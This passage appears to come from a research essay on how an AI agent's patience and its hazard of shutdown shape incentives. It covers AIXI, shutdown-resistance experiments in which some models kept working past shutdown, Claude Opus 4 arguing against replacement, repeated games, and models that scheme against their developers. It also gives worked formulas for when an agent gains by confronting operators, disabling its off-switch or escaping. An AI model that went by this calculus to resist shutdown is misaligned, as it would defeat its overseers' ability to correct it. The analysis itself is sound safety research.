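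The plantation shows one possible source of that cost. Timestep Dominance doesn't settle whether to sell or wait, and most investments have the same structure, with a cost now and a return only if the agent lasts. Designers would need to add a rule for these cases, and one candidate is to give every possible length of life a fixed weight, regardless of its probability. A benefit at step 100 counts in every life that lasts that long, so its total weight is the sum of those lives' weights. Like a survival function, this total shrinks as the delay grows, but it doesn't change with the hazard. If the fixed weights matched a hazard of 1 percent, the agent would value the later 20 units at 7.3 even if its operators had promised never to shut it down.

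This agent would act much like the immortal but impatient Agent A. Within a life of any given length, it would not care when a benefit arrived. But its discounting would no longer correspond to any real danger, so an observer could easily conclude it was impatient.

### AIXI and the chance of death

AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler environments more weight at first, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could carry out this calculation, but researchers can prove theorems about how AIXI would behave.

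Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, start from the fact that AIXI's probabilities for all possible next percepts, which should add up to 1, can add up to less. A percept is the observation and reward that the environment returns after each action. The total can fall short because some programs stop producing output and no general method can identify all of them in advance.

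Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying at that step. AIXI chooses each action in response to a history that ends with a percept, so if no percept arrives, it can never act again. If there are two possible percepts, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.29, the remaining 1 percent is the chance of death.

Martin and colleagues prove that each policy's value stays the same if the missing probability leads instead to an end state with zero reward, as in the earlier construction for Markov decision processes. AIXI therefore values death at exactly zero, although nobody specified that value. Their definition of value also includes an ordinary discount factor, so an AIXI agent can be impatient as well as mortal.

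Because the value of death stays at zero, the range of the rewards determines whether the agent avoids or seeks death. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent expects 0.6 at every step. It avoids death, which would replace these rewards with zeros. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the agent expects −0.4 at every step and seeks death, because zero is now better. In most models, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the agent's behavior, because the end state's reward shifts too, but here death has no explicit reward to shift.

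Martin and colleagues prove two results about a version of AIXI that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once, provided another action has a higher expected value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was able to, but acknowledge that an agent seeking its own destruction could also be dangerous.

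The change of scale does not affect the discount factor or the hazard, so two agents can be equally patient and face equal risks while one tries to stay running and the other tries to shut itself down. An agent's efforts to stay running are therefore poor evidence of its patience unless we also know how it values no longer running.

AIXI doesn't know its environment, and it can learn about its own mortality only from surviving. Suppose its true environment has a 1 percent chance of killing it at every step. AIXI also considers a safe environment that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills it. Each step it survives is slightly more likely in the safe environment, so its belief in the dangerous one falls by 1 percent relative to its belief in the safe one. AIXI can't learn from its own death, which is the only evidence that could favour the dangerous environment.

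If those were the only two possibilities and AIXI initially assigned them equal probability, its estimated hazard would fall from 0.5 percent to 0.27 percent after 100 steps and 0.007 percent after 500. Martin and colleagues prove that in the full model, AIXI's estimated chance of death on the path it actually follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk.

This is an extreme case of the learning that Sozou's agent does. AIXI updates its beliefs correctly, because an agent with a 1 percent hazard per step has less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 500 steps, so few such agents live long enough to be so badly wrong. But an unusually lucky survivor would barely discount later rewards for the risk of death, even though the danger had not changed.

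AIXI becomes confident of surviving only the risks it has already taken. In one example, the agent can stay where it is, which is safe, or jump off a cliff, which is fatal. It never jumps, so it learns nothing about the cliff from surviving and can go on believing that a jump would kill it.

A real AI system could have better evidence about its hazard than its own survival. Its operators might tell it when they plan to replace it, or it might read about what happened to earlier versions. Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently from AIXI.

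### Shutdown experiments with language models

Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 leading language models resist shutdown. They gave each model a series of math problems. Partway through, the model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

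An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted 2 percent of the time. Thorstad doubts that these results show a widespread problem. They come from a single study of a harmless task, and most of the resistance that remained after the first instruction came from one model.

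Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* looks for the reason with a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its standard is stricter, and the model counts as complying only if it asks for the next problem immediately. Even pausing to save its work counts as a failure.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No warning about shutdown | 7% |
| A warning that shutdown might come, with an instruction to allow it | 84% |
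| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over the problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from about 1,000 trials. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions. When Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, its written reasoning showed that it was looking for a way to finish the task or save its progress. The DeepMind researchers conclude that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive does, though their results don't rule out a mild preference for staying on.

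A reader of the post disagreed, arguing that a model might well recognise that avoiding shutdown is useful for its task but give more weight to an explicit instruction. The reader expected such reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. Another participant replied that the experiment was evidence only of a model protecting one particular task, not of a general habit of self-preservation.

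The results are consistent with an agent that wants the problems solved, or one that values only its reward for the task, since neither has a reason to keep running once the task is done. They are evidence against a strong desire to keep running for its own sake, at least in these models and with these instructions.

But neither experiment measures patience, because the models never had to choose between a smaller benefit soon and a larger one later. Patient and impatient agents would both have a reason to finish a short list of problems. The models were also told outright about the shutdown, so the experiments can't show how a model's choices change when the chance of shutdown rises from 1 to 2 percent.

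### Repeated games with a stated chance of ending

In experiments on repeated games, researchers vary the chance that a prisoner's dilemma will end after each round and tell language models what that chance is, as economists do with human players.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which mutual cooperation paid 3 points each and mutual defection 1, while a player who defected alone got 5 and left the other with nothing. With these payoffs, the prospect of losing the other player's cooperation is enough to deter defection only if the chance of another round is at least one half. (*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) calculates minimum chances of this kind for a range of games.)

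| Chance of ending after each round | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini played much as it should in theory. It cooperated less as the game became more likely to end, and almost stopped when cooperation was no longer worthwhile. GPT-4o mini didn't follow this pattern, and cooperated most when there was the least reason to. Gemini's explanations of its moves sometimes included the chance of the game ending as a reason to collect points quickly.

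Part of that rise might be an artefact. With a 75 percent chance of ending, the average game lasts little more than one round, so most moves are opening moves and a cooperative player has few defections to answer. Each tournament also ran only once, and the mix of opponents changed as successful strategies multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) repeated Dal Bó's experiment with six language models in place of human players. In the experiment's game, cooperation is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least 54 percent.

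| Chance of another round | People | Average of six models | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 33% | 100% | 31% | 3% |
| 50% | 27% | 38% | 100% | 48% | 9% |
| 75% | 38% | 38% | 99% | 37% | 4% |

People cooperated more as the chance of another round grew, but the models' average cooperation rate barely changed. Individual models differed widely, with Claude 3.5 nearly always cooperating and o1 nearly always defecting, whatever the chance. The wording of the rules had more effect than the chance of another round. The models cooperated 16 percent of the time when the instructions announced a single round, and 33 percent when the instructions described a repeated game with no chance of a second round, which is the same game.

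The results of more recent experiments also conflict. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) used a game in which players decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help others, with discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. Most models cooperated more when the factor was higher, especially those that reason at length before acting. In *CoopEval* (2026), however, letting players see each other's past behaviour increased cooperation more when further rounds were less likely, which is the opposite of what theory predicts.

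Some models stop cooperating when they know a game is in its last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had 25 models play ten-round games. Some cooperated more than 54 percent of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, while others mostly kept cooperating to the end. Because the models knew which round was last, this doesn't show how they would weigh a constant risk of the game ending in any round.

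Even Gemini's well-judged play doesn't show that it is patient. Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models to maximise their total score, so giving less weight to unlikely later rounds was part of doing the task well. A person with no patience could make the same calculation for a client. The risk of ending also applied to the game, not the model, which lost nothing of its own when a game ended.

To measure a model's patience, researchers would have to give it a task in which it had goals of its own, offer it smaller results soon or larger ones later, and vary the stated chance of shutdown. If the model discounted only because of shutdown, its discounting should disappear when that chance fell to zero. Some of the later results should arrive whether or not the model was still running, as in the proposed test with delayed sums that go to a person's family. An agent that cares about the state of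 the world would discount those results only if it was impatient.

### Whether models treat the risk as real

Such a test would work only if the model treated the stated risk as real. In DeepMind's experiment, in 33 percent of the trials where Gemini failed to comply, it expressed uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The share was 89 percent among the smaller number of failures that followed a warning.

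The newest models may be harder to test in this way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states to look for signs that it believed it was being tested. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, that belief appeared to shape a substantial choice, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of how the belief changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

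In the system card for the previous versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. That rating concerns how much harm a model might do, and a model could be safe or dangerous at any level of patience. The audit figure is more relevant to patience because a model that regards a threatened shutdown as fictional has no reason to discount for it. Such a model could give later results full weight in a test and still discount them heavily once it believed the danger was real.

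## How a falling shutdown hazard changes an AI agent's incentives

In the plantation example, an AI agent that valued only what it received while running sold the trees at once for 10 units, because a 1 percent risk of shutdown at each step reduced the value of waiting for 20 units to 7.3. If the operators come to trust the agent and the risk falls to 0.1 percent, waiting is worth 18.1 units, so the agent lets the trees grow.

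A lower shutdown hazard makes the agent plan further ahead, and it also gives the agent less reason to interfere with its off-switch. If the agent could remove the risk of shutdown entirely, it would wait and collect the full 20 units. When the risk is 1 percent, that is 10 units more than it would get from selling now, its best option otherwise. When the risk is 0.1 percent, removing it gains the agent only 1.9 units.

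But the plantation yields a benefit only once. An agent that expects benefits at every step has more to lose, and its future becomes more valuable as the hazard falls. Its reason to resist shutdown may then grow or shrink, depending on how impatient it is and what else could end it.

### What an impatient agent would pay

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an agent that earns one unit of reward per step and has a discount factor γ. If it cooperates with its operators, they shut it down with probability p at each step. It can instead confront them, which means taking control so that nobody can ever shut it down. Confrontation always succeeds, but the agent loses C units of reward and earns nothing in the step when it confronts them.

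The risk of shutdown is separate from γ in this model, so γ represents only impatience. The two policies are worth:

Cooperate: 1 + γ(1 − p) + γ²(1 − p)² + ... = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

Confront: −C + γ + γ² + γ³ + ... = −C + γ/(1 − γ)

Confrontation is better if its cost is below

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ at 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1 percent, cooperating is worth 50.25 units and a future without shutdown is worth 99. The agent should therefore be willing to give up as much as 48.75 units, or almost 49 steps of reward, to end the risk. The table applies the same formula to other risks.

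| Shutdown risk per step | Value of cooperating (γ = 0.99) | Largest cost worth paying (γ = 0.99) | Lowest γ at which a free confrontation pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 | 0.760 |
| 1% | 50.25 | 48.75 | 0.909 |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 | 0.969 |
| 0.01% | 99.0 | Nothing | 0.990 |

At a risk of 0.01 percent, the agent should cooperate even if it would lose only one step by confronting. Ending the risk would gain it only 0.98 units, less than the 1 unit the step is worth.

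The last column shows how patient an agent must be to confront its operators at zero cost. Saklakov's threshold is γ = 1/(1 + √p), which rises towards 1 as the risk p falls. Expressed as a discount rate, the threshold is √p. An agent facing a 1 percent risk will cooperate if it discounts by more than 10 percent per step, and one facing a 0.01 percent risk will cooperate if it discounts by more than 1 percent.

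Saklakov concludes that a misaligned agent, one whose goals don't fit human interests, will almost inevitably have an incentive to eliminate its off-switch, especially if it is patient or sees even a small risk of shutdown. The formula supports the point about patience, but at any fixed discount factor, the incentive disappears once the risk is small enough. Saklakov also suggests that people could keep the risk of shutdown low to avoid provoking an agent that would otherwise be safe.

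Saklakov argues that if an agent would gain from confrontation, people who know this will shut it down first, so no stable peace is possible. But in that argument, the agent's incentive is the same whether or not people trust it. If trust meant that they would never shut it down, C* would be −1, and even a very patient agent would only lose a step by confronting them. Distrust can make confrontation more attractive. An agent with a confrontation cost of 60 units should cooperate when the shutdown risk is 1 percent and fight when it is 10 percent, so people who prepare to shut it down could cause the conflict they fear. Saklakov acknowledges that expecting an attack would strengthen the agent's incentive to confront, but doesn't include this in the model.

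The model also treats disabling a switch and overpowering humanity as the same action, although the first might be easy and the second almost impossible. It assumes that nothing else can end the agent after a confrontation, and that the agent earns the same reward with or without human help. Each of these assumptions makes confrontation look more attractive than it probably would be.

### What a patient agent would pay

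Saklakov's agent is always at least slightly impatient. The figures below extend Saklakov's reasoning to an agent with zero pure time preference and are not from the paper.

If only shutdown can end a patient agent, and shutdown has probability p at each step, the agent can expect to run for 1/p steps if it cooperates and infinitely many if it removes the risk. Removing any shutdown hazard, however small, is therefore worth an infinite amount to the agent. This result depends on the future having no time limit.

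In practice, hardware could fail, the developer could go bankrupt, or a war could destroy the data centre. Let q be the residual hazard from all such causes. Small hazards roughly add, so the agent can expect about 1/(p + q) steps if it cooperates and 1/q if it removes the shutdown hazard. It gains

1/q − 1/(p + q)

An attempt to remove the hazard might also fail. If failure has probability f and ends the agent at once, the attempt is worth (1 − f)/q, so the agent gains from trying only if f is below p/(p + q). The table assumes a residual hazard q of 0.1 percent.

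| Shutdown hazard | Expected steps if it cooperates | Gain from removing the shutdown hazard | An attempt pays if its chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | 909 steps | 91% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 500 steps | 50% |
| 0.01% | 909 | 91 steps | 9% |

At a shutdown hazard of 1 percent, the agent should try to disable its shutdown switch even if the attempt will probably fail, because it has little to lose. At 0.01 percent, it should try only if it is more than 91 percent sure of success.

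However, an agent that is rarely at risk has more to lose from a particular shutdown. If the operators announced that they would switch the agent off at the next step, it would lose 91 expected steps at the old hazard of 1 percent, but 909 at 0.01 percent. A low average hazard gives the agent little reason to disable the switch in advance, but it does not make the agent more willing to accept a shutdown once the operators have decided on one.

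### Why the order of the limits matters

What happens to the residual hazard determines whether the incentive to resist shutdown vanishes as the shutdown hazard falls. The next table shows how many steps a patient agent gains by removing the shutdown hazard.

| Shutdown hazard | Residual hazard 1% | Residual hazard 0.1% | Residual hazard 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 909 | 9,901 |
| 0.1% | 9.1 | 500 | 9,091 |
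| 0.01% | 1.0 | 91 | 5,000 |

The gain shrinks towards zero if only the shutdown hazard falls, and grows without limit if only the residual hazard falls. If both start at 1 percent and fall together, the gain rises from 50 steps to 500 and then 5,000.

Making shutdown rarer therefore removes the incentive only if the agent still has some other reason to discount, such as impatience. Saklakov's agent, which has a discount factor of 0.99 and no residual hazard, gains almost exactly as much as the patient agent with a residual hazard of 1 percent, apart from the step it loses by acting.

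The more reliable the system, the lower the shutdown hazard must be for a patient agent to leave its switch alone. If an attempt to disable the switch takes 100 steps and the residual hazard is 0.1 percent, the agent should leave the switch alone when the shutdown hazard is below about 0.011 percent. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable, cutting the residual hazard to 0.01 percent, that threshold falls roughly a hundredfold, to about 0.0001 percent.

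The reason an agent is short-sighted also matters, as it did with Agents A and B. A patient agent with a shutdown hazard of 10 percent and a residual hazard of 0.1 percent turns down most rewards that are far off, much as an immortal agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would, but it would gain 990 expected steps if the shutdown hazard were removed.

### Thornley's trade-off between patience and safety

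Thornley's Third Theorem in *The Shutdown Problem* establishes a more general connection between patience and resistance to shutdown, without assuming that agents maximise an expected sum. It requires their preferences to be complete and transitive, and not to depend on which other options are available. The agents must also be indifferent between two lives that bring the same benefits at each step and end in shutdown at the same time.

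Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. To be useful, it should at least prefer finding 101 facts in the second step to finding 50 in the first. If it is also indifferent between shutting down after the first step and running for a second step without finding anything, it must prefer finding nothing in the first step and 101 facts in the second to finding 50 facts and shutting down. It will therefore give up 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding 101.

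A more patient agent will sacrifice more now for a later gain. With a discount factor of 0.4, the 101 facts are worth about 40 now, so the agent wouldn't sacrifice 50 for them. With no pure time preference, it would sacrifice up to 100. The theorem also covers agents that prefer to shut down, which will make similar sacrifices to cause a shutdown.

The example compares certain shutdown with certain survival. If the agent maximises the expected number of facts and the chance of shutdown is p, preventing shutdown saves 101 × p facts on average. Giving up 50 facts to prevent it is therefore worthwhile only if p is above 49.5 percent. At a risk of 1 percent, the agent should give up no more than about one fact. The theorem shows how patience affects how much an agent will give up to prevent shutdown, but it doesn't account for how likely shutdown is or how much prevention actually requires the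 agent to give up.

Thornley suggests that developers might make agents safer by training them to be impatient, though this would also make them less useful. Under Saklakov's formula, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 wouldn't confront its operators over a 1 percent risk, even if doing so carried no penalty. But the same agent would take 1 unit now over 37,000 units in 100 steps, so nobody could rely on it for long projects. As discussed in the previous section, training with a steep discount also doesn't guarantee that the agent will become impatient.

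Another option is to train agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable, because an agent might learn to avoid only the methods that its developers trained against, such as blocking access to the button. It could still mislead its operators or build a decoy button. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity to interfere. A patient agent will put more effort into finding methods that its training missed.

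### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind don't show that agents would resist shutdown in the cases that matter most, where continuing would cause a catastrophe. Thorstad's dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running and still prefer to shut down if its operators ask.

A shutdown request is also evidence that continuing could lead to catastrophe. Suppose an agent expects to do 100 units of good by continuing if no catastrophe occurs, and knows that a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm. If the request raises its estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 1 percent, the expected value of continuing is 99 − 100, or −1, and it should shut down. When the harm is far away, a patient agent has a stronger reason to shut down than an impatient one. An agent with a discount factor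 of 0.99 per step would give a catastrophe 500 steps from now less than 1 percent of its full weight.

Thorstad directs these objections at Thornley's First Theorem, which states that agents that prefer to keep running will try to prevent shutdown. The objections also limit what follows from the Third Theorem, since an agent that respects its operators' wishes may see no benefit in an extra step gained by defying them. They fail for an agent that doesn't care what people want or is badly mistaken about what is harmful. Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must separately defend the assumption that the agent is like this.

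Saklakov represents an aligned agent, one whose goals fit human interests, as having an enormous or infinite cost of confrontation, but a modest dislike of defying people can be enough to prevent confrontation. With a discount factor of 0.99, that dislike needs to outweigh only 48.75 units at a shutdown risk of 1 percent, or 8 units at 0.1 percent. A patient agent with a residual hazard of 0.1 percent would need a dislike worth 909 or 500 units at the same two risks. Thornley's worry about weak aversions therefore becomes less pressing as the shutdown hazard falls, although nobody can yet measure an agent's aversion in these units.

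Thorstad also criticises a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that depends on the agent being patient. In their model, an agent enters a situation unlike any in its training, where it can shut down or move to other states, some of which it can keep returning to. When γ is close enough to 1, the agent's choice depends mainly on the rewards it can keep receiving in the long run, so any state it can keep returning to could be a better choice than shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards consistent with its training. Under this assumption, the more states the agent can keep returning to, the less likely shutdown is to be the best choice.

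Thorstad objects that agents generalise from their training. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. Similarly, a system that has learned to honour shutdown requests in many situations will probably honour them in new ones. The objection is persuasive for situations that resemble the training, but less so for one in which an agent could permanently escape human control, because developers can't safely train it in that situation.

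In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Saklakov uses this theorem to argue that almost all goals favour avoiding shutdown. The theorem compares how many options each action leaves open. Shutdown leaves only one, so most ways of assigning rewards to states favour a different action.

Thorstad points out that one could replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep forever. By the same theorem, most assignments of rewards would then favour counting sheep. If that prediction seems implausible for real agents, the argument about shutdown is doubtful too, because it counts possibilities in the same way. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent that avoids shutdown would try to take power from humanity, which is a much larger step.

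None of this undermines the calculations with residual hazards, which concern an agent already known to want to keep running. But we can't use them to tell how common such agents will be.

### When behaviour affects the risk

The calculations so far assume that the operators are equally likely to shut an agent down however it behaves, unless it escapes their control. Saklakov mentions that operators might shut an agent down because they see misbehaviour, but keeps the probability fixed. If good behaviour lowers the risk of shutdown, a patient agent has a reason to behave well.

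For example, an agent earns 1 unit per step if it follows its instructions and 1.2 if it cuts corners. The shutdown hazard per step is 0.1 percent if it follows instructions and 1 percent if it cuts corners, and the residual hazard adds 0.1 percent in either case. By the earlier formula u/(δ + h), a patient agent (δ = 0) expects 500 units from following instructions and 109 from cutting corners, so it follows instructions. An agent would cut corners if its rate of pure time preference were above 4.3 percent per step.

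Patience also makes imperfect supervision more effective. If the operators notice only some of the corner-cutting, the extra risk of shutdown shrinks in proportion. A patient agent will still follow instructions if they notice more than about 4 percent of it, whereas an agent with a pure time preference of 1 percent per step will do so only if they notice more than about 27 percent.

The benefit depends on the difference between the two hazards. If the operators became reluctant to shut the agent down, and the hazard fell to 0.01 percent however it behaved, cutting corners would be worth 1,091 units and following instructions only 909, so the falling hazard would encourage misbehaviour. If the hazard fell to 0.01 percent only for agents that follow instructions, following instructions would become more attractive.

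A patient agent might still try to escape so that it could cut corners without any risk of shutdown. If success would be worth 1,200 units and failure would mean shutdown, the agent should try when its chance of success is above 42 percent. Lowering the hazard for good behaviour to 0.01 percent raises that threshold to 76 percent. The higher threshold helps deter an agent that doubts it could escape, but not one that is confident of success. The example also assumes that operators can tell good behaviour from bad. If they can't, the agent has a reason only to appear well behaved.

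### Successors and the case for bargaining early

An AI model that behaves well may still be replaced by a better one. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers models that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to take over, with less than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. In its opening story, such a model is in use in March 2028 and a more capable one arrives that December. The early model has little to gain by waiting for a better opportunity, because it will probably be obsolete by then.

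An agent with a lower hazard might postpone an attempt to take control instead of abandoning it. Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance of succeeding now and would have a 50 percent chance in 100 steps. If its total hazard is 5 percent per step, waiting reduces its chance to 0.3 percent, so it should act now. If the hazard is 1 percent per step, waiting raises its chance to 18 percent. Saklakov's model excludes this possibility because confrontation always succeeds in it, so the agent never gains by delaying.

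Redwood Research doubts that the early model could rely on its successor to continue its work, since the successor may have different goals and it would be hard for the early model to shape them in secret.

Redwood Research therefore thinks developers could offer such a model a deal. The model would reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, or report security flaws. In return, the developer would donate to a foundation that would spend the money on the model's behalf, within legal and safety limits.

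Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of seizing control, would get nothing if it failed, and believes there is a 50 percent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. A deal is better for the model than an attempt if the payment is worth more than 2 percent of the value of control. A later model with a 30 percent chance of success would want more than 60 percent. This is a strong reason to negotiate early, though the estimate leaves out other options, such as sabotage that helps a successor take over.

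The developer might not be able to check whether the model kept its side of the deal until much later. Redwood Research suggests withholding most of the payment until then, but notes that this won't work if the model has a high discount rate. A payment of 1,000 units due in 500 steps is worth only 6.6 units now to an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. A patient agent that expects to be gone by then could still give the payment full weight, apart from doubts about the promise, if the foundation would use it for a goal the agent cares about.

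### Promises to preserve retired models

A developer can also make retirement less final by keeping a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic will also interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

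One of Anthropic's reasons was safety. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, especially by a model that did not share its values. It preferred ethical methods, but sometimes took harmful actions when the test gave it no other options.

If an agent regards storage as a pause, preserving retired models lowers the hazard that retirement poses. Suppose a patient agent faces a 1 percent risk of retirement per step and a residual hazard of 0.1 percent, and believes that a retired model has a 90 percent chance of running again. Its effective risk from retirement falls to 0.1 percent per step, and the expected running time it would gain by preventing retirement falls from 909 steps to 500. The length of the pause doesn't matter to this agent, but an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values a future that resumes after 500 steps less than 1 percent as much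 as one that continues now.

But Anthropic has promised only to store models, not to run them again. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and gave it a place to publish essays after it asked for a way to share its reflections. Anthropic did not commit to doing this for every model, because the cost rises with each one it keeps running. Storage would also do little for an agent that cares about unfinished work. If the plantation's trees need constant care, they will die while the agent is inactive.

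An agent might not regard a stored copy as its own survival. *Model weight preservation* compares storing a model's weights to keeping a dead person's DNA and later using it to create someone with the same genes, who would be a different person. Weights encode much more of a model's psychology than DNA does of a person's, but the essay argues that even an exact psychological double would not be the same individual. An agent that identified with one conversation or one running copy could therefore fear retirement as much as before. The essay still describes the promise to preserve weights as a good precedent for cooperation with later systems.

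Preserving a model's weights also creates a safety risk. The essay quotes Olle Haggstrom's objection that this could be reckless if the model turned out to have extremely dangerous abilities, since someone might steal the weights or the model might copy itself elsewhere. A promise to preserve all but dangerous models would reduce this risk, but it would give less reassurance to the models most likely to resist.

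There is little evidence so far on whether such promises affect behaviour. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models were strongly averse to retirement and newer ones are much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. Anthropic says it tries to train models to respond to retirement more positively, so their calmer answers may reflect that training rather than a belief that storage will let them survive.
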